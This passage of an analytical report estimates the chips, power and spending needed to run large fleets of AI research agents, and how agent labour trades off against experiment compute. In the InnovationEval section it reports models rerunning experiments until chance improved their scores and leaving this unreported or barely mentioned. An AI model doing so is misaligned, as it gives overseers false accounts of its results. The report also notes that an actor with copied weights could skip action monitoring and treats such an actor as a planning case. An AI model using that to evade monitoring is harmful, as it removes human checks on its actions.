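| 90th percentile | over $7,000 | $11,000 | $23,000 |

The median quadrupled in about two months. This is consistent with Emberson's analysis for Epoch AI, *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, which fits growth curves to the same spending.

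Running time seems to have grown more slowly. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that by October each researcher ran 5.7 eight-hour agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as much as in May. Assuming a five-day work week, that is about 8 agent workdays per human workday, or 2.6 times the August figure of 3.1. An hour of agent time therefore probably became more expensive, perhaps because researchers switched to a more expensive model. The software developer Willison (2026) guesses that an earlier jump in late July came when staff got access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

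Each researcher uses 5.7 workdays of agent labour a day, equivalent to 1.9 agents running around the clock, so a fleet of 1,000 agents would match the agent labour of about 530 OpenAI researchers. Applying the same allowance for weekends to the August figure gives about 1,350 researchers, rather than the 970 calculated earlier for a working day.

### Why a median understates the total

The median doesn't show how much the heaviest users spend, and they probably account for most of the bill. In October, the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers each used at least $23,000 a day, and the next 40% each used at least $2,400. Even if the other half had used nothing, the average would have been about $3,260, a third more than the median.

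The real average is likely to be a good deal higher. Spending of this kind often roughly follows a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the amounts form a bell curve. The average is then

mean = median × exp(σ²/2), where σ = ln(90th percentile / median) / 1.28

With the October figures, σ is about 1.76 and the mean is about $11,400, nearly five times the median.

*State of AI coding spend* (2026) reports the actual mean along with the median and 90th percentile, so we can test this formula against it. Among 792 developers on a public usage board, median lifetime use was worth $1,285 and the 90th percentile was $6,494. The formula predicts a mean of about $2,860, and the actual mean was $2,904. The top tenth of users accounted for 51% of spending. These developers are self-selected, but their spending is lopsided in the same way.

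OpenAI's distribution may have a thinner upper tail than the formula assumes. If the average researcher ran 46 agent-hours a day, a mean of $11,400 a day works out to about $250 per agent-hour, far more than in other published cases. The lower bound of $3,260 a day works out to about $70. The true average is probably between $3,260 and $11,400 a day, so multiplying the median by the number of researchers would underestimate the total by a factor of 1.4 to 5.

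Heavy use also spreads quickly. OpenAI reports that in June the top 1% of Codex users across the company regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day. By October, the average for the research organisation was three quarters of that.

### Agents at Anthropic

Anthropic's September 2026 disclosure gives the size of its fleet, about 30,000 agents at any one time, but not its spending, which models the agents ran or how large their contexts were. The count may also leave out some supporting inference, such as monitoring. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an online monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out, and that a second system analyses the activity afterwards. About 100,000 transcripts a week then go to further review. If the monitors are language models, they also use tokens. An actor running copied weights could skip this monitoring, though it would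 have less protection against agents that damage its own systems.

### Tokens per agent-hour

Figures from a large software project can be used to estimate how many tokens each agent consumes. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw creator burned through $1.3 million in OpenAI API tokens* (2026) describes a dashboard that Peter Steinberger, a developer employed by OpenAI, posted online. His team of three ran roughly 100 coding agents on OpenClaw, an open-source project. In 30 days the agents made 7.6 million requests and used 603 billion tokens, worth $1.3 million at API prices.

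If all 100 agents ran without a break, each used about 8.4 million tokens an hour and made a request every 34 seconds, averaging 79,000 tokens per request. Most of those tokens must have been earlier conversation that the agents sent back to the model. If 96% of all the tokens were cached, as in the Claude Code logs described earlier, the chips had to process only about 335,000 tokens per agent each hour.

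At OpenClaw's rate, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would use 6 trillion tokens a day, including cached ones. But by the earlier estimate, each agent made only about 45 decisions an hour, compared with OpenClaw's 106 requests. If each decision takes one request of the same size as OpenClaw's, the total falls to 2.6 trillion. Both estimates assume that software maintenance resembles research, which is doubtful for agents that spend hours waiting for experiments.

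According to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude agents closed 97% of a performance gap in an AI safety experiment, while two human researchers closed about 23% in a week. The agents took 800 hours and cost about $18,000. The project was unusually well suited to automation because the agents could measure their progress against a score.

| Work | Agent-hours | Cost | Cost per agent-hour |
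|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, 30 days | up to 72,000 | $1.3 million | $18 or more |
| Anthropic's safety experiment | 800 | $18,000 | about $23 |
| Average OpenAI researcher, one day in October | 46 | at least $3,260 | at least $70 |

### Why a dollar of API use is not a dollar of hardware

The price per token varies. OpenClaw's bill works out to $2.16 per million tokens. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that the average price fell from over $2 per million tokens in June to 99 cents on 5 September. $600 buys about 280 million tokens at OpenClaw's price and about 600 million at 99 cents per million.

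The price also depends on speed. Steinberger's agents used Fast Mode, which returns answers sooner for a higher price. *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* (daily.dev) puts the same month's work at about $300,000 without Fast Mode. Part of the difference reflects hardware use, since a chip that serves each session faster can serve fewer sessions. The rest may be an extra charge that customers are willing to pay for speed.

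Flat-rate subscriptions can cause the opposite error, because a subscriber's bill may be much smaller than the cost of the hardware they use. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that OpenAI let OpenClaw's users run agents through Codex for $23 a month. Anthropic barred subscribers from using such tools because it considered the compute demands unsustainable at a fixed price.

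OpenAI's researchers don't pay API prices. Mink notes in the AI newsletter The Rundown that the published figures don't show what the company spends internally. API prices have to cover the provider's margin, staff and research as well as its chips. Cached input further complicates the conversion because providers usually charge less for it than for new input, and the discount may not match the saving in hardware.

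A hardware estimate based on spending alone could easily be off by a factor of two or three, as an example with invented rates shows. Suppose an accelerator rents for $4 an hour, or $96 a day. Daily API spending of $2,400 would then rent 25 accelerators. If 60% of the API price went on things other than hardware, the work would need only 10. If the operator's own chips also stood idle half the time, it would need 20. A count of agents and their token use is a safer basis for estimating hardware.

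### How much token use varies

The same model can use very different numbers of tokens on two runs of the same problem. In a newspaper column on memory demand, Lee (2026) cites research in which token use varied 30-fold between such runs, and the model couldn't predict its own use beforehand. The account is secondhand and doesn't name the model or the task, so the 30-fold figure is best taken as an example of how large the variation can be.

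The variation makes small pilots misleading. Suppose nine runs in ten use 1 million tokens and the tenth uses 30 million. The median is 1 million, but the mean is 3.9 million. A pilot of ten runs has a 35% chance of including no long run, and the operator would then plan for about a quarter of the real load. With 30,000 agents on separate tasks, average use across the fleet would be within a few per cent of the mean at nearly any moment. A large fleet therefore needs proportionally less spare capacity than a small one, provided its agents don't all start large jobs at once.

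The energy an agent uses also depends on how it works. Lee describes experiments at KAIST, a South Korean university, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. An agent that repeatedly reviewed and revised its answers used 136.5 times the GPU energy of an ordinary chatbot reply. Exploring several solutions in parallel took less than half as much energy and raised accuracy from 67% to 82%. The factor of 136.5 isn't an inference multiplier for research agents, because it compares an agent with a single chatbot reply, and an ordinary research agent already takes many turns.

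### Cost per success

If attempts are independent and the operator can recognise success, the average number of attempts per success is one divided by the success rate. OpenAI's November update estimates how often agents finished research tasks on their own:

| Research task | Success rate | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% | 1.3 |
| Tasks that take a person 2–4 hours | 46% | 2.2 |
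| Tasks that take a person 4–8 hours | 35% | 2.9 |
| Launching training runs | 35% | 2.9 |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% | 4 |

The last column is a rough guide, because repeated attempts are mostly on the hardest tasks. OpenAI also cautions that researchers may have changed the tasks they delegate, which would affect the success rates.

Each attempt also usually costs more on harder tasks. Ord's essay on the costs of AI agents put GPT-5's cost at about $13 for each hour the work would take a person on 45-minute tasks, and $120 on two-hour tasks. The cost per task rose about 25-fold, from about $10 to $240, while the task became less than three times as long.

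Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős, a September 2026 test on very hard mathematics, seems to be a more extreme case. Its official run reportedly allowed $300 or 72 hours per problem. All attempts together reportedly cost over $220,000 and produced five reported solutions. That is at least $44,000 per solution, nearly 150 times the $300 limit. Most of the money presumably went to failed attempts, and an operator can't know in advance which problems will go unsolved.

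### A range for the inference multiplier

These results allow a rough estimate of the inference multiplier for research. The values below combine measured success rates with assumptions about how an operator would work. The expenditure horizon, which METR (2026) proposed to summarise an agent's ability on optimisation problems, may eventually give a firmer basis.

| Estimate | Multiplier | Way of working |
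|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | About two attempts per task, with little review |
| Middle | 5 | About three attempts per task, each with a substantial review |
| High | 30 | A hundred runs on a quarter of tasks, and about five on the rest |

The low value is close to the 2.2 attempts per success on tasks of two to four hours. It suits a fleet that does routine work in which failures, such as a crashed training run, are easy to detect.

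The middle value is 5, based on 2.9 attempts per success on tasks of four to eight hours and assuming each review takes about three quarters as much capacity as the attempt it checks. Writing inference code also comes to 5, with four attempts and reviews that each take a quarter as much capacity as an attempt. The middle value is the most reasonable default because most research output needs some checking and agents still fail at many of the longer tasks.

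The high value applies to a fleet that works on many problems near the limit of the model's ability and has checkers good enough to make a hundred runs worthwhile. It is the same order of magnitude as the twentyfold increase in token budget that AISI tested on cyber tasks. Individual problems may justify far more runs, but a few such problems can account for most of the average. Running 1% of tasks a thousand times adds 10 to the multiplier for the whole fleet.

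The multiplier applies to the number of tasks, not the number of agents. Anthropic's 30,000 agents presumably already include retries and reviewers, so matching them takes capacity for 30,000 sessions. At a multiplier of 5, those sessions would cover about 6,000 tasks at a time. Working on 30,000 tasks at once would take 150,000 sessions.

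## How many accelerators a fleet of research agents needs

A short formula gives the number of chips:

accelerators = concurrent agents × inference multiplier ÷ agents served per accelerator

This calculation assumes that each agent has one task in progress. With a multiplier of 5, 1,000 agents load the hardware as heavily as 5,000 ordinary sessions. If each chip can serve 50 sessions at once, the operator needs 100 chips. For a fleet matching Anthropic's 30,000 agents, the multiplier is 1, because that count presumably already includes retries.

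The formula assumes every chip is always in use. An operator who keeps a tenth of the chips spare for repairs and busy periods should divide the result by 0.9.

### Fleet sizes on two chips

The table uses the June 2026 AgentPerf figures for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which are 57.5 agents per GB300 and 1.4 per H200.

| Concurrent agents | Inference multiplier | GB300s | H200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 18 | 710 |
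| 1,000 | 10 | 170 | 7,100 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 1,700 | 71,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 | 520 | 21,400 |
| 30,000 | 10 | 5,200 | 214,000 |
| 30,000 | 100 | 52,000 | 2.1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 17,400 | 714,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | 174,000 | 7.1 million |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 1.7 million | 71 million |

At the default multiplier of 5, 30,000 agents need about 2,600 GB300s or 107,000 H200s.

The smallest GB300 figure, 18 chips, is misleading because 18 chips on their own would perform worse than 18 chips in a full rack of 72. The smallest sensible purchase is therefore one rack, which can serve about 4,100 agents. A fleet of 1,000 agents could use a multiplier of 4 without more hardware.

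No one could obtain as many H200s as the largest figure requires. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected the whole world to have 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

AgentPerf no longer publishes agent counts, so the best update comes from Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index of November 2026. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), each request in the index's workload has 262,000 tokens of cached context and about 1,000 new tokens. By the index's measure, a GB300 has 8 times the capacity of an H200, and the VR200, from NVIDIA's next generation, has 2.2 times the capacity of a GB300.

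Applying those ratios to AgentPerf's GB300 figure gives about 7 agents per H200 and 126 per VR200. A fleet of 30,000 agents would then need 4,200 H200s (a fifth of the number in the table) or 240 VR200s. The calculation mixes two workloads, so it is only a rough correction.

Long contexts also reduce the number of agents that each newer chip can serve. A context of 262,000 tokens is nearly ten times AgentPerf's average. If the memory needed for caches is the limit, a GB300 could serve about 6 agents with contexts of that length, and 30,000 of them would need about 5,100 GB300s.

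### Power and rent

At the rates in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, running 30,000 agents takes 0.5 megawatts on GB300s or 11.5 megawatts on H200s, counting only the GPUs. Dean's 2025 forecast assumed that the whole data centre's peak power is 1 kilowatt per H200 or 1.7 kilowatts per B200. The table below uses the B200 value for the GB300.

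The assumed rents are $4 an hour for a GB300 and $3 for an H200. Dean put the total cost of owning an H200 at $40,000 and a B200 at $50,000, so these rents would cover that in about a year and a half.

| 30,000 agents on | Inference multiplier | Data-centre power | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300s | 1 | 0.9 MW | $50,000 |
| GB300s | 5 | 4.4 MW | $250,000 |
| GB300s | 100 | 89 MW | $5 million |
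| H200s | 1 | 21 MW | $1.5 million |
| H200s | 5 | 107 MW | $7.7 million |
| H200s | 100 | 2,100 MW | $154 million |

By the AgentPerf figures, an ordinary agent costs about 7 cents an hour on a GB300 and $2.14 on an H200, or about 31 times as much. With the eightfold gap from Epoch AI's index, it would cost 6 times as much. NVIDIA's claim of up to 10 times lower cost per million tokens for the GB300 falls between the two. Running a model of this size at these speeds is therefore expensive on older chips, but probably less so than the AgentPerf figures suggest.

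### What a frontier model might need

The results so far are for an open model that its developer designed to be cheap to serve. A copied frontier model could need far more hardware. The best clue to how much more is an Epoch AI estimate of how many agents the world's chips could support.

Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start from high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to an AI chip's processor, because its supply limits how many chips manufacturers can make. They convert projected shipments for 2025 through 2027 into GB300-equivalents and multiply by the number of agents that one GB300 can serve. They conclude that agents running today's top models without a break could work as many hours as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. Each agent counts as 4.2 employees because it works 168 hours a week instead of about 40, so the estimate equals roughly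 33 to 167 million agents running at once.

The hardware in Li and Bye's central estimate could run about 1.9 billion agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. At AgentPerf's figure of 57.5 agents per chip, that implies about 33 million GB300-equivalents. Each of those chips would run only 1 to 5 frontier agents.

This is an inference from rounded totals, but it is plausible. Closed frontier models may well have more active parameters, and a long context alone brings DeepSeek V4 Pro down to about 6 agents per chip. It changes the hardware requirement a great deal:

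| Concurrent agents, multiplier 1 | GB300s with DeepSeek V4 Pro | GB300s with a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 18 | 200–1,000 |
| 30,000 | 520 | 6,000–30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 17,400 | 200,000–1 million |

At a multiplier of 5, a fleet of 30,000 frontier agents would need 30,000 to 150,000 GB300s, with a data-centre load of about 50 to 255 megawatts. For an actor with copied frontier weights, this range is better for planning than the AgentPerf figures.

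Li and Bye's global total is what the hardware could do if all of it were installed. They note that slow data-centre construction could delay the hardware's use, and that demand may not grow fast enough to keep so many agents busy.

### A cross-check from spending

In August 2026, the median OpenAI researcher used over $600 of inference a day at API prices. If a thousand researchers each used that much, their usage would come to $600,000 a day, enough to rent about 6,300 GPUs at $4 per GPU-hour or 8,300 at $3.

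At OpenAI's August ratio of agents to staff, a thousand researchers keep about 1,030 agents running around the clock. By the serving formula, those agents need 18 GB300s if they run on DeepSeek V4 Pro, about 350 times fewer than the spending estimate.

Much of this gap comes from the choice of model. OpenAI's researchers use frontier models. At 1 to 5 agents per GB300, the same fleet needs about 210 to 1,030 chips, and the spending estimate is still 6 to 30 times higher than that.

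Prices could account for most of the rest, because API customers pay for more than the chips. Li and Bye calculate that a fifth of the hardware would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year if it served paying customers at current API prices. A fifth of 33 million GPUs is 6.6 million, so each would bring in $45 to $92 an hour, or 11 to 23 times the assumed rent of $4.

Such a margin seems unlikely to last. Li and Bye's figures put leading developers' revenue at about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it keeps growing fivefold a year, well short of the revenue those API prices imply. Providers may have to cut prices or leave chips idle. Some of the apparent margin may also be a real hardware cost, since providers need extra chips to answer quickly and to handle busy hours.

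Cached text widens the gap further. When an agent resends a long history hundreds of times, the provider charges for it each time, even if at a discount, but the history takes up the same memory whether the agent makes ten requests an hour or a hundred.

The $600 median also understates total spending. Researchers averaged at least $940 a day each in August, even if the lower half used nothing. At that rate, a thousand researchers would have spent enough to rent at least 9,800 GPUs around the clock at $4 an hour.

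For an operator with its own chips, the serving formula gives a better estimate than API spending, which is more useful as a rough upper limit on the number of chips. If the formula gives more chips than the API bill could rent, the assumed number of agents per chip is almost certainly too low, because few providers could keep selling inference for less than their hardware costs.

### Digital workers on OpenAI's chips

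Other published estimates start from the hardware and ask how large a workforce it could support. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million "digital workers" on tasks that its models could already do. Each one represents a full working day of human output per day. The calculation has four steps:

1. **Chips.** Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI had 1.1 million H100-equivalents and devoted 44% of them, or about 480,000, to inference.
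2. **Computation.** At 5% to 30% of their rated speed, these chips perform about 10²⁵ operations a day.
3. **Tokens.** Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 had 50 to 300 billion active parameters, so each token would take 100 to 600 billion operations. The chips could then produce 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
4. **Workers.** Dividing daily tokens by the number of tokens in a human workday gives the number of workers.

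Epoch AI checked the third step against ChatGPT's traffic of about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, plus a quarter more for API use, that comes to 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining both methods gave a median of 19 trillion.

The fourth step is much less certain, because human work isn't measured in tokens. One conversion uses the speed of human thought, which Epoch AI puts at 380 words a minute. At that speed, a person thinks about 240,000 tokens in eight hours, so 19 trillion tokens would equal eight hours of work by 80 million people.

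The other conversion uses software tasks that METR had timed with human programmers. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a full workday. At that rate, the same 19 trillion tokens would do the work of only 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch AI combined the two conversions to get its median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million.

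A token from a model that rambles or retries accomplishes less than a token of human thought, so the conversion from measured tasks is more relevant to research. However, that conversion covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, and a different model may use more or fewer tokens.

For comparison, Epoch AI also used an older method, dividing OpenAI's computation by that of a human brain. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same chips could support only about 100,000 workers. That figure depends on a very uncertain guess about the brain and doesn't account for how efficiently a language model works.

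The estimate of 7 million implies 15 workers per H100-equivalent, which is high for agents. In AgentPerf, an H200 serves 1.4 agents at 20 tokens a second each. Even writing continuously, they would together produce 2.4 million tokens a day, or 0.3 to 3 human workdays at METR's rates. Agents need much longer contexts than most ChatGPT conversations, and Epoch AI's calculation accounts for this only by assuming low utilisation.

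### The AI 2027 compute forecast

AI 2027 is a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. Dean wrote its compute forecast in April 2025, before any developer had a fleet of research agents on the scale of Anthropic's.

Dean expects the leading company to use 6% of its computing power to run research agents. In the first quarter of 2027, that is about 400,000 H100-equivalents, enough to run 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model at 230 tokens a second each. By the fourth quarter, the forecast has 1 million H100-equivalents running 600,000 copies of a 2-trillion-parameter model at 430 tokens a second each. The forecast's summary instead gives about 1 million copies at 500 words a second, which is about 2.6 times as many total tokens per second as in its detailed table.

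Dean bases the number of copies on memory and bandwidth, assuming the company has its own inference chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory and 720 terabytes a second of bandwidth. At 4 bits per parameter, the 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 terabytes. Setting aside another 1.8 terabytes for other purposes leaves 11 terabytes for caches, enough for 440 sessions of 20,000 tokens. The chip has to read about 16 terabytes to write one token in every session, so each session gets 45 tokens a second.

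The company could instead spread one copy of the weights over ten chips and run only ten sessions on it. These are Dean's results for 1,000 chips:

| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips per set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Sessions per set of weights | 440 | 10 |
| Total copies | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 19.8 million | 1.35 million |

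Running each copy 30 times faster reduces the number of copies by a factor of 440 and total output by a factor of about 15, because far fewer sessions share the weights on each chip. An estimate of how many copies the hardware can run is therefore of little use without their speed. The fastest case assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no delay, so real output could be lower.

Dean's cache works out to 1.25 megabytes per token, about 36 times as much as DeepSeek V4 Pro's. If frontier models use similarly compact caches, memory would limit the number of copies much less than the forecast assumes. But the forecast also depends on a custom chip with about 60 times the memory of a GB300, so estimating the number of copies for hardware that can be rented today would require redoing the calculation from the start.

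### Counting AGIs

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. BlueDot Impact's *Counting AGIs* asks how many copies could run when the first such system arrives. It argues that this number would determine how suddenly the world changes. If copies were expensive to run, little would change at first, but 100 million copies as productive as typical American workers would be like doubling the US workforce.

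One of the essay's approaches assumes that the developer uses its training hardware to run the finished model. Arithmetic alone gives a surprisingly general answer. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, and inference takes about two. If the chips work equally efficiently in both cases, they can write three tokens in the time that they took to train on one:

copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time × tokens per second per copy)

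The number of copies a training cluster can run doesn't depend on the model's size, because a larger model needs proportionally more hardware to train as well as to run. Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in 100 days. Its cluster can then run about 390,000 copies, each producing 13 tokens, or about 10 words, a second. *Counting AGIs* quotes a similar estimate for GPT-4, about 300,000 copies at 10 words a second.

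It is generous to assume that chips are as efficient in inference as in training. Dean assumes that they reach 40% of their rated speed in training, while Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for inference. With those values, the number of copies in the example falls to between 49,000 and 290,000. For agents with long contexts, it would be near the low end of that range or below it.

This method says little about an actor that has copied weights but no training cluster.

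### The input that matters most

The published estimates differ partly because they count different things. Epoch AI's October 2025 figures imply about 460 tokens a second per H100-equivalent and Dean's imply 170 to 260, a difference of less than a factor of three. But Epoch AI gets about 15 workers per H100-equivalent and Dean gets fewer than one copy, because Epoch AI counts human workdays and Dean counts very fast sessions.

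For a fixed number of agents, the hardware requirement depends most on the number of agents per chip. The table shows how much each input changes that requirement over the input's plausible range.

| Input | Range | Change in accelerators needed |
|---|---|---|
| Model and context length | 57.5 down to 1 agent per GB300 | 58 times |
| Chip | GB300 or H200 | 8 to 41 times |
| Inference multiplier | 2 to 30 | 15 times |
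| Spare capacity | none to a tenth of the chips | 1.1 times |

Generation speed can matter even more, as Dean's extremes show, but the operator can choose it. Research agents that spend hours waiting for experiments don't need to generate 1,350 tokens a second.

Because these factors multiply, the estimates for a fleet of 30,000 agents range from about 1,000 GB300s, for a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro at a multiplier of 2, to 900,000, for a frontier model that fits only one agent per chip at a multiplier of 30. Measuring how many sessions of the actual model one rack can serve would narrow this range more than refining the other inputs would, and anyone with the weights and a single rack can do it.

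### Why an agent is not a researcher

Li and Bye convert agents to employees by hours alone, so 30,000 agents equal 126,000 full-time staff. If all 30,000 wrote continuously at 20 tokens a second, they would produce about 52 billion tokens a day. Measured in tokens instead, their daily work equals 216,000 human workdays at the speed of human thought, but only 6,500 to 65,000 at the rates from METR's tasks. Real agents would write less because they also pause for tools and experiments.

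No conversion of this kind adds skills that the model lacks, so if a project needs judgement that the model doesn't have, running more copies won't supply it. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* listed a test of six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met its standard for an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index.

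Copies of one model also tend to have the same blind spots. A thousand of them may propose similar ideas and miss the same errors, because they lack the varied training and hunches of a thousand human researchers. Different prompts and tools help somewhat. Even when the ideas differ, many steps in research depend on earlier results, so twelve agents won't finish in a month a project that takes one agent a year.

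Anthropic's experience suggests how much less an agent-hour is worth than a researcher-hour. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the combined staff of all frontier laboratories at around 10,000, many of them not researchers. If the two kinds of hour were worth the same, Anthropic's 30,000 agents would have added more than ten times that workforce to a single company. METR estimated that progress there had roughly doubled. A lack of chips for experiments may explain part of the shortfall, and would hold back human researchers too, but the agents still made far less progress than skilled people probably would have made in the same number of hours.

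## The compute that experiments need on top of inference

An idea for a better training method is of little use until someone trains a model with it, and training uses the same kind of chip that runs the agents. The fleet totals in the previous section cover only the agents. An operator who wants research from a fixed stock of chips has to move some of them from agents to experiments.

### A production function for research

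Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine into output. In AI research the two main inputs are labour, from people or agents, and experiment compute, the chip time that tests take. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this version:

pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

Increasing both labour and compute tenfold makes progress ten times faster, but increasing labour alone tenfold makes it only 3.5 times faster. A laboratory with a tenth of the compute can keep the same pace with 6.6 times the labour.

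The exponents come from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt thought the title's claim about Anthropic's Mythos model was very unlikely. If the claim were true and compute stayed the same, the formula would give a 2.1-fold increase in the pace of progress.

At the opposite extreme, research needs labour and compute in fixed proportions, and the scarcer one limits progress. Extra agents add nothing once all the chips for experiments are in use. The elasticity of substitution, a measure from economics of how easily one input replaces another, is 0 for fixed proportions and 1 for Tadepalli's formula. If it is above 1, a laboratory could make some progress without any experiments.

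### Splitting 10,000 accelerators

Suppose an operator has 10,000 GB300s and a frontier model, and each chip can serve three agents, the middle of the earlier estimate of 1 to 5. Under Tadepalli's formula, each input's best share of the chips equals its exponent, so 5,500 chips should run 16,500 agents and the other 4,500 should run experiments.

In the fixed-proportions case, suppose the agents on one chip produce enough ideas to keep four other chips busy with experiments. The best split is then 2,000 chips for agents and 8,000 for experiments. The table gives the pace of progress as a percentage of the fastest pace possible under each assumption.

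| Chips for agents | Agents | Chips for experiments | Tadepalli's formula | Fixed proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 53% | 50% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 74% | 100% |
| 3,500 | 10,500 | 6,500 | 92% | 81% |
| 5,500 | 16,500 | 4,500 | 100% | 56% |
| 9,000 | 27,000 | 1,000 | 67% | 13% |
| 9,900 | 29,700 | 100 | 25% | 1% |

An operator who doesn't know which assumption is closer to the truth could use about 3,500 chips for agents, which does fairly well under both. Using nearly all the chips for agents is a bad choice under either.

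The estimated benefit of more efficient serving software also depends on which of the two assumptions is used. If each chip could serve twice as many agents, progress would speed up by 46% under Tadepalli's formula but by only 11% with fixed proportions. The gain is smaller with fixed proportions because the operator would move some chips from agents to experiments but would still be short of experiment chips.

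### METR's expenditure horizon

In July 2026, METR proposed comparing agents with people using a measure called the expenditure horizon, which includes the cost of experiments as well as labour. An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and a human expert, each given that amount, achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the expert on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The measure is based on the assumption that agents find the easy improvements cheaply and then run out of ideas sooner than people do.

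METR studied the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a set accuracy on eight H100s as fast as possible. Since May 2024, contributors have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2 minutes. METR interviewed two of the most prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the effort behind each record. METR concluded that a 1% speedup takes roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

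METR then had six models start from a March 2026 record of about 86 seconds, with up to $10,000 per run for model calls and GPU time. It retested their programs many times, because a lucky timing can look like progress. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had made no improvement, GPT-5.5 had gained about 1%, and Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5%. By METR's estimate, $10,000 of human work would have produced a speedup of about 4%. The models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300.

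Experiments accounted for 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its set-up was wasteful, since it gave each agent continuous use of 32 H100s. At that rate, the 10,000 chips in the example above could run experiments for only about 300 agents. But METR doesn't think cheaper experiments would have changed the horizons much or produced a larger speedup. GPT-5.5 wrote about 650 variants of the program, most of which only adjusted settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth about half of GPT-5.5's speedup and 60% of Opus 4.8's.

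The horizons depend heavily on the estimate of human cost. Opus 4.8's horizon would fall from $3,300 to $120 if people needed only $1,000 for each 1%, and rise to $14,400 if they needed $10,000. The tested models are also old by now. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

### InnovationEval

Epoch AI has tested two of those newer models on a more open-ended task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) presents early results from InnovationEval, which measures whether a model can discover a machine-learning technique as good as one that human researchers recently published. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training method, a way to improve a model after its main training. They had no internet access and had never seen the paper that Epoch AI used for comparison. That paper introduced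 Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

Neither model's method came close to matching SDPO's gains. Fable 5's brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gains on a generous reading, but it slowed training, and Sol seems to have copied existing methods. After adjusting for training time and excluding the parts that broke the task's rules, Owen and Bye put the gain from Sol's method at 15% of SDPO's.

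Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention it. An operator therefore needs to set aside extra compute to repeat the agents' experiments independently.

Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still fell short of its results. GPT-6 Astra did best, by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. So the models also had trouble carrying out an idea they probably already knew. This is a single task, though, and Owen and Bye say recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

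The allowance of 3,000 GPU-hours is small for a laboratory, but giving it to each of the 16,500 agents in the 5,500-chip split would occupy the 4,500 experiment chips for about 460 days. Most agents in a fleet that size would have to share projects or do work that needs few experiments.

### Who gets the credit at Anthropic

Agents have achieved more when they worked with people. On 5 November 2026, METR published an estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled compared with March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, and METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Anthropic's researchers told METR that they used AI mainly as an assistant, and that fully autonomous contributions played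 a smaller part.

The estimate depends heavily on the choice of data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. The index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the real improvement.

METR saw no sign that a shortage of experiment compute, training compute, data or algorithmic ideas would significantly hold Anthropic back over the next 12 months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, according to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the assessment at length. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's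 *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that disclosing what drives the speedup could give others a roadmap.

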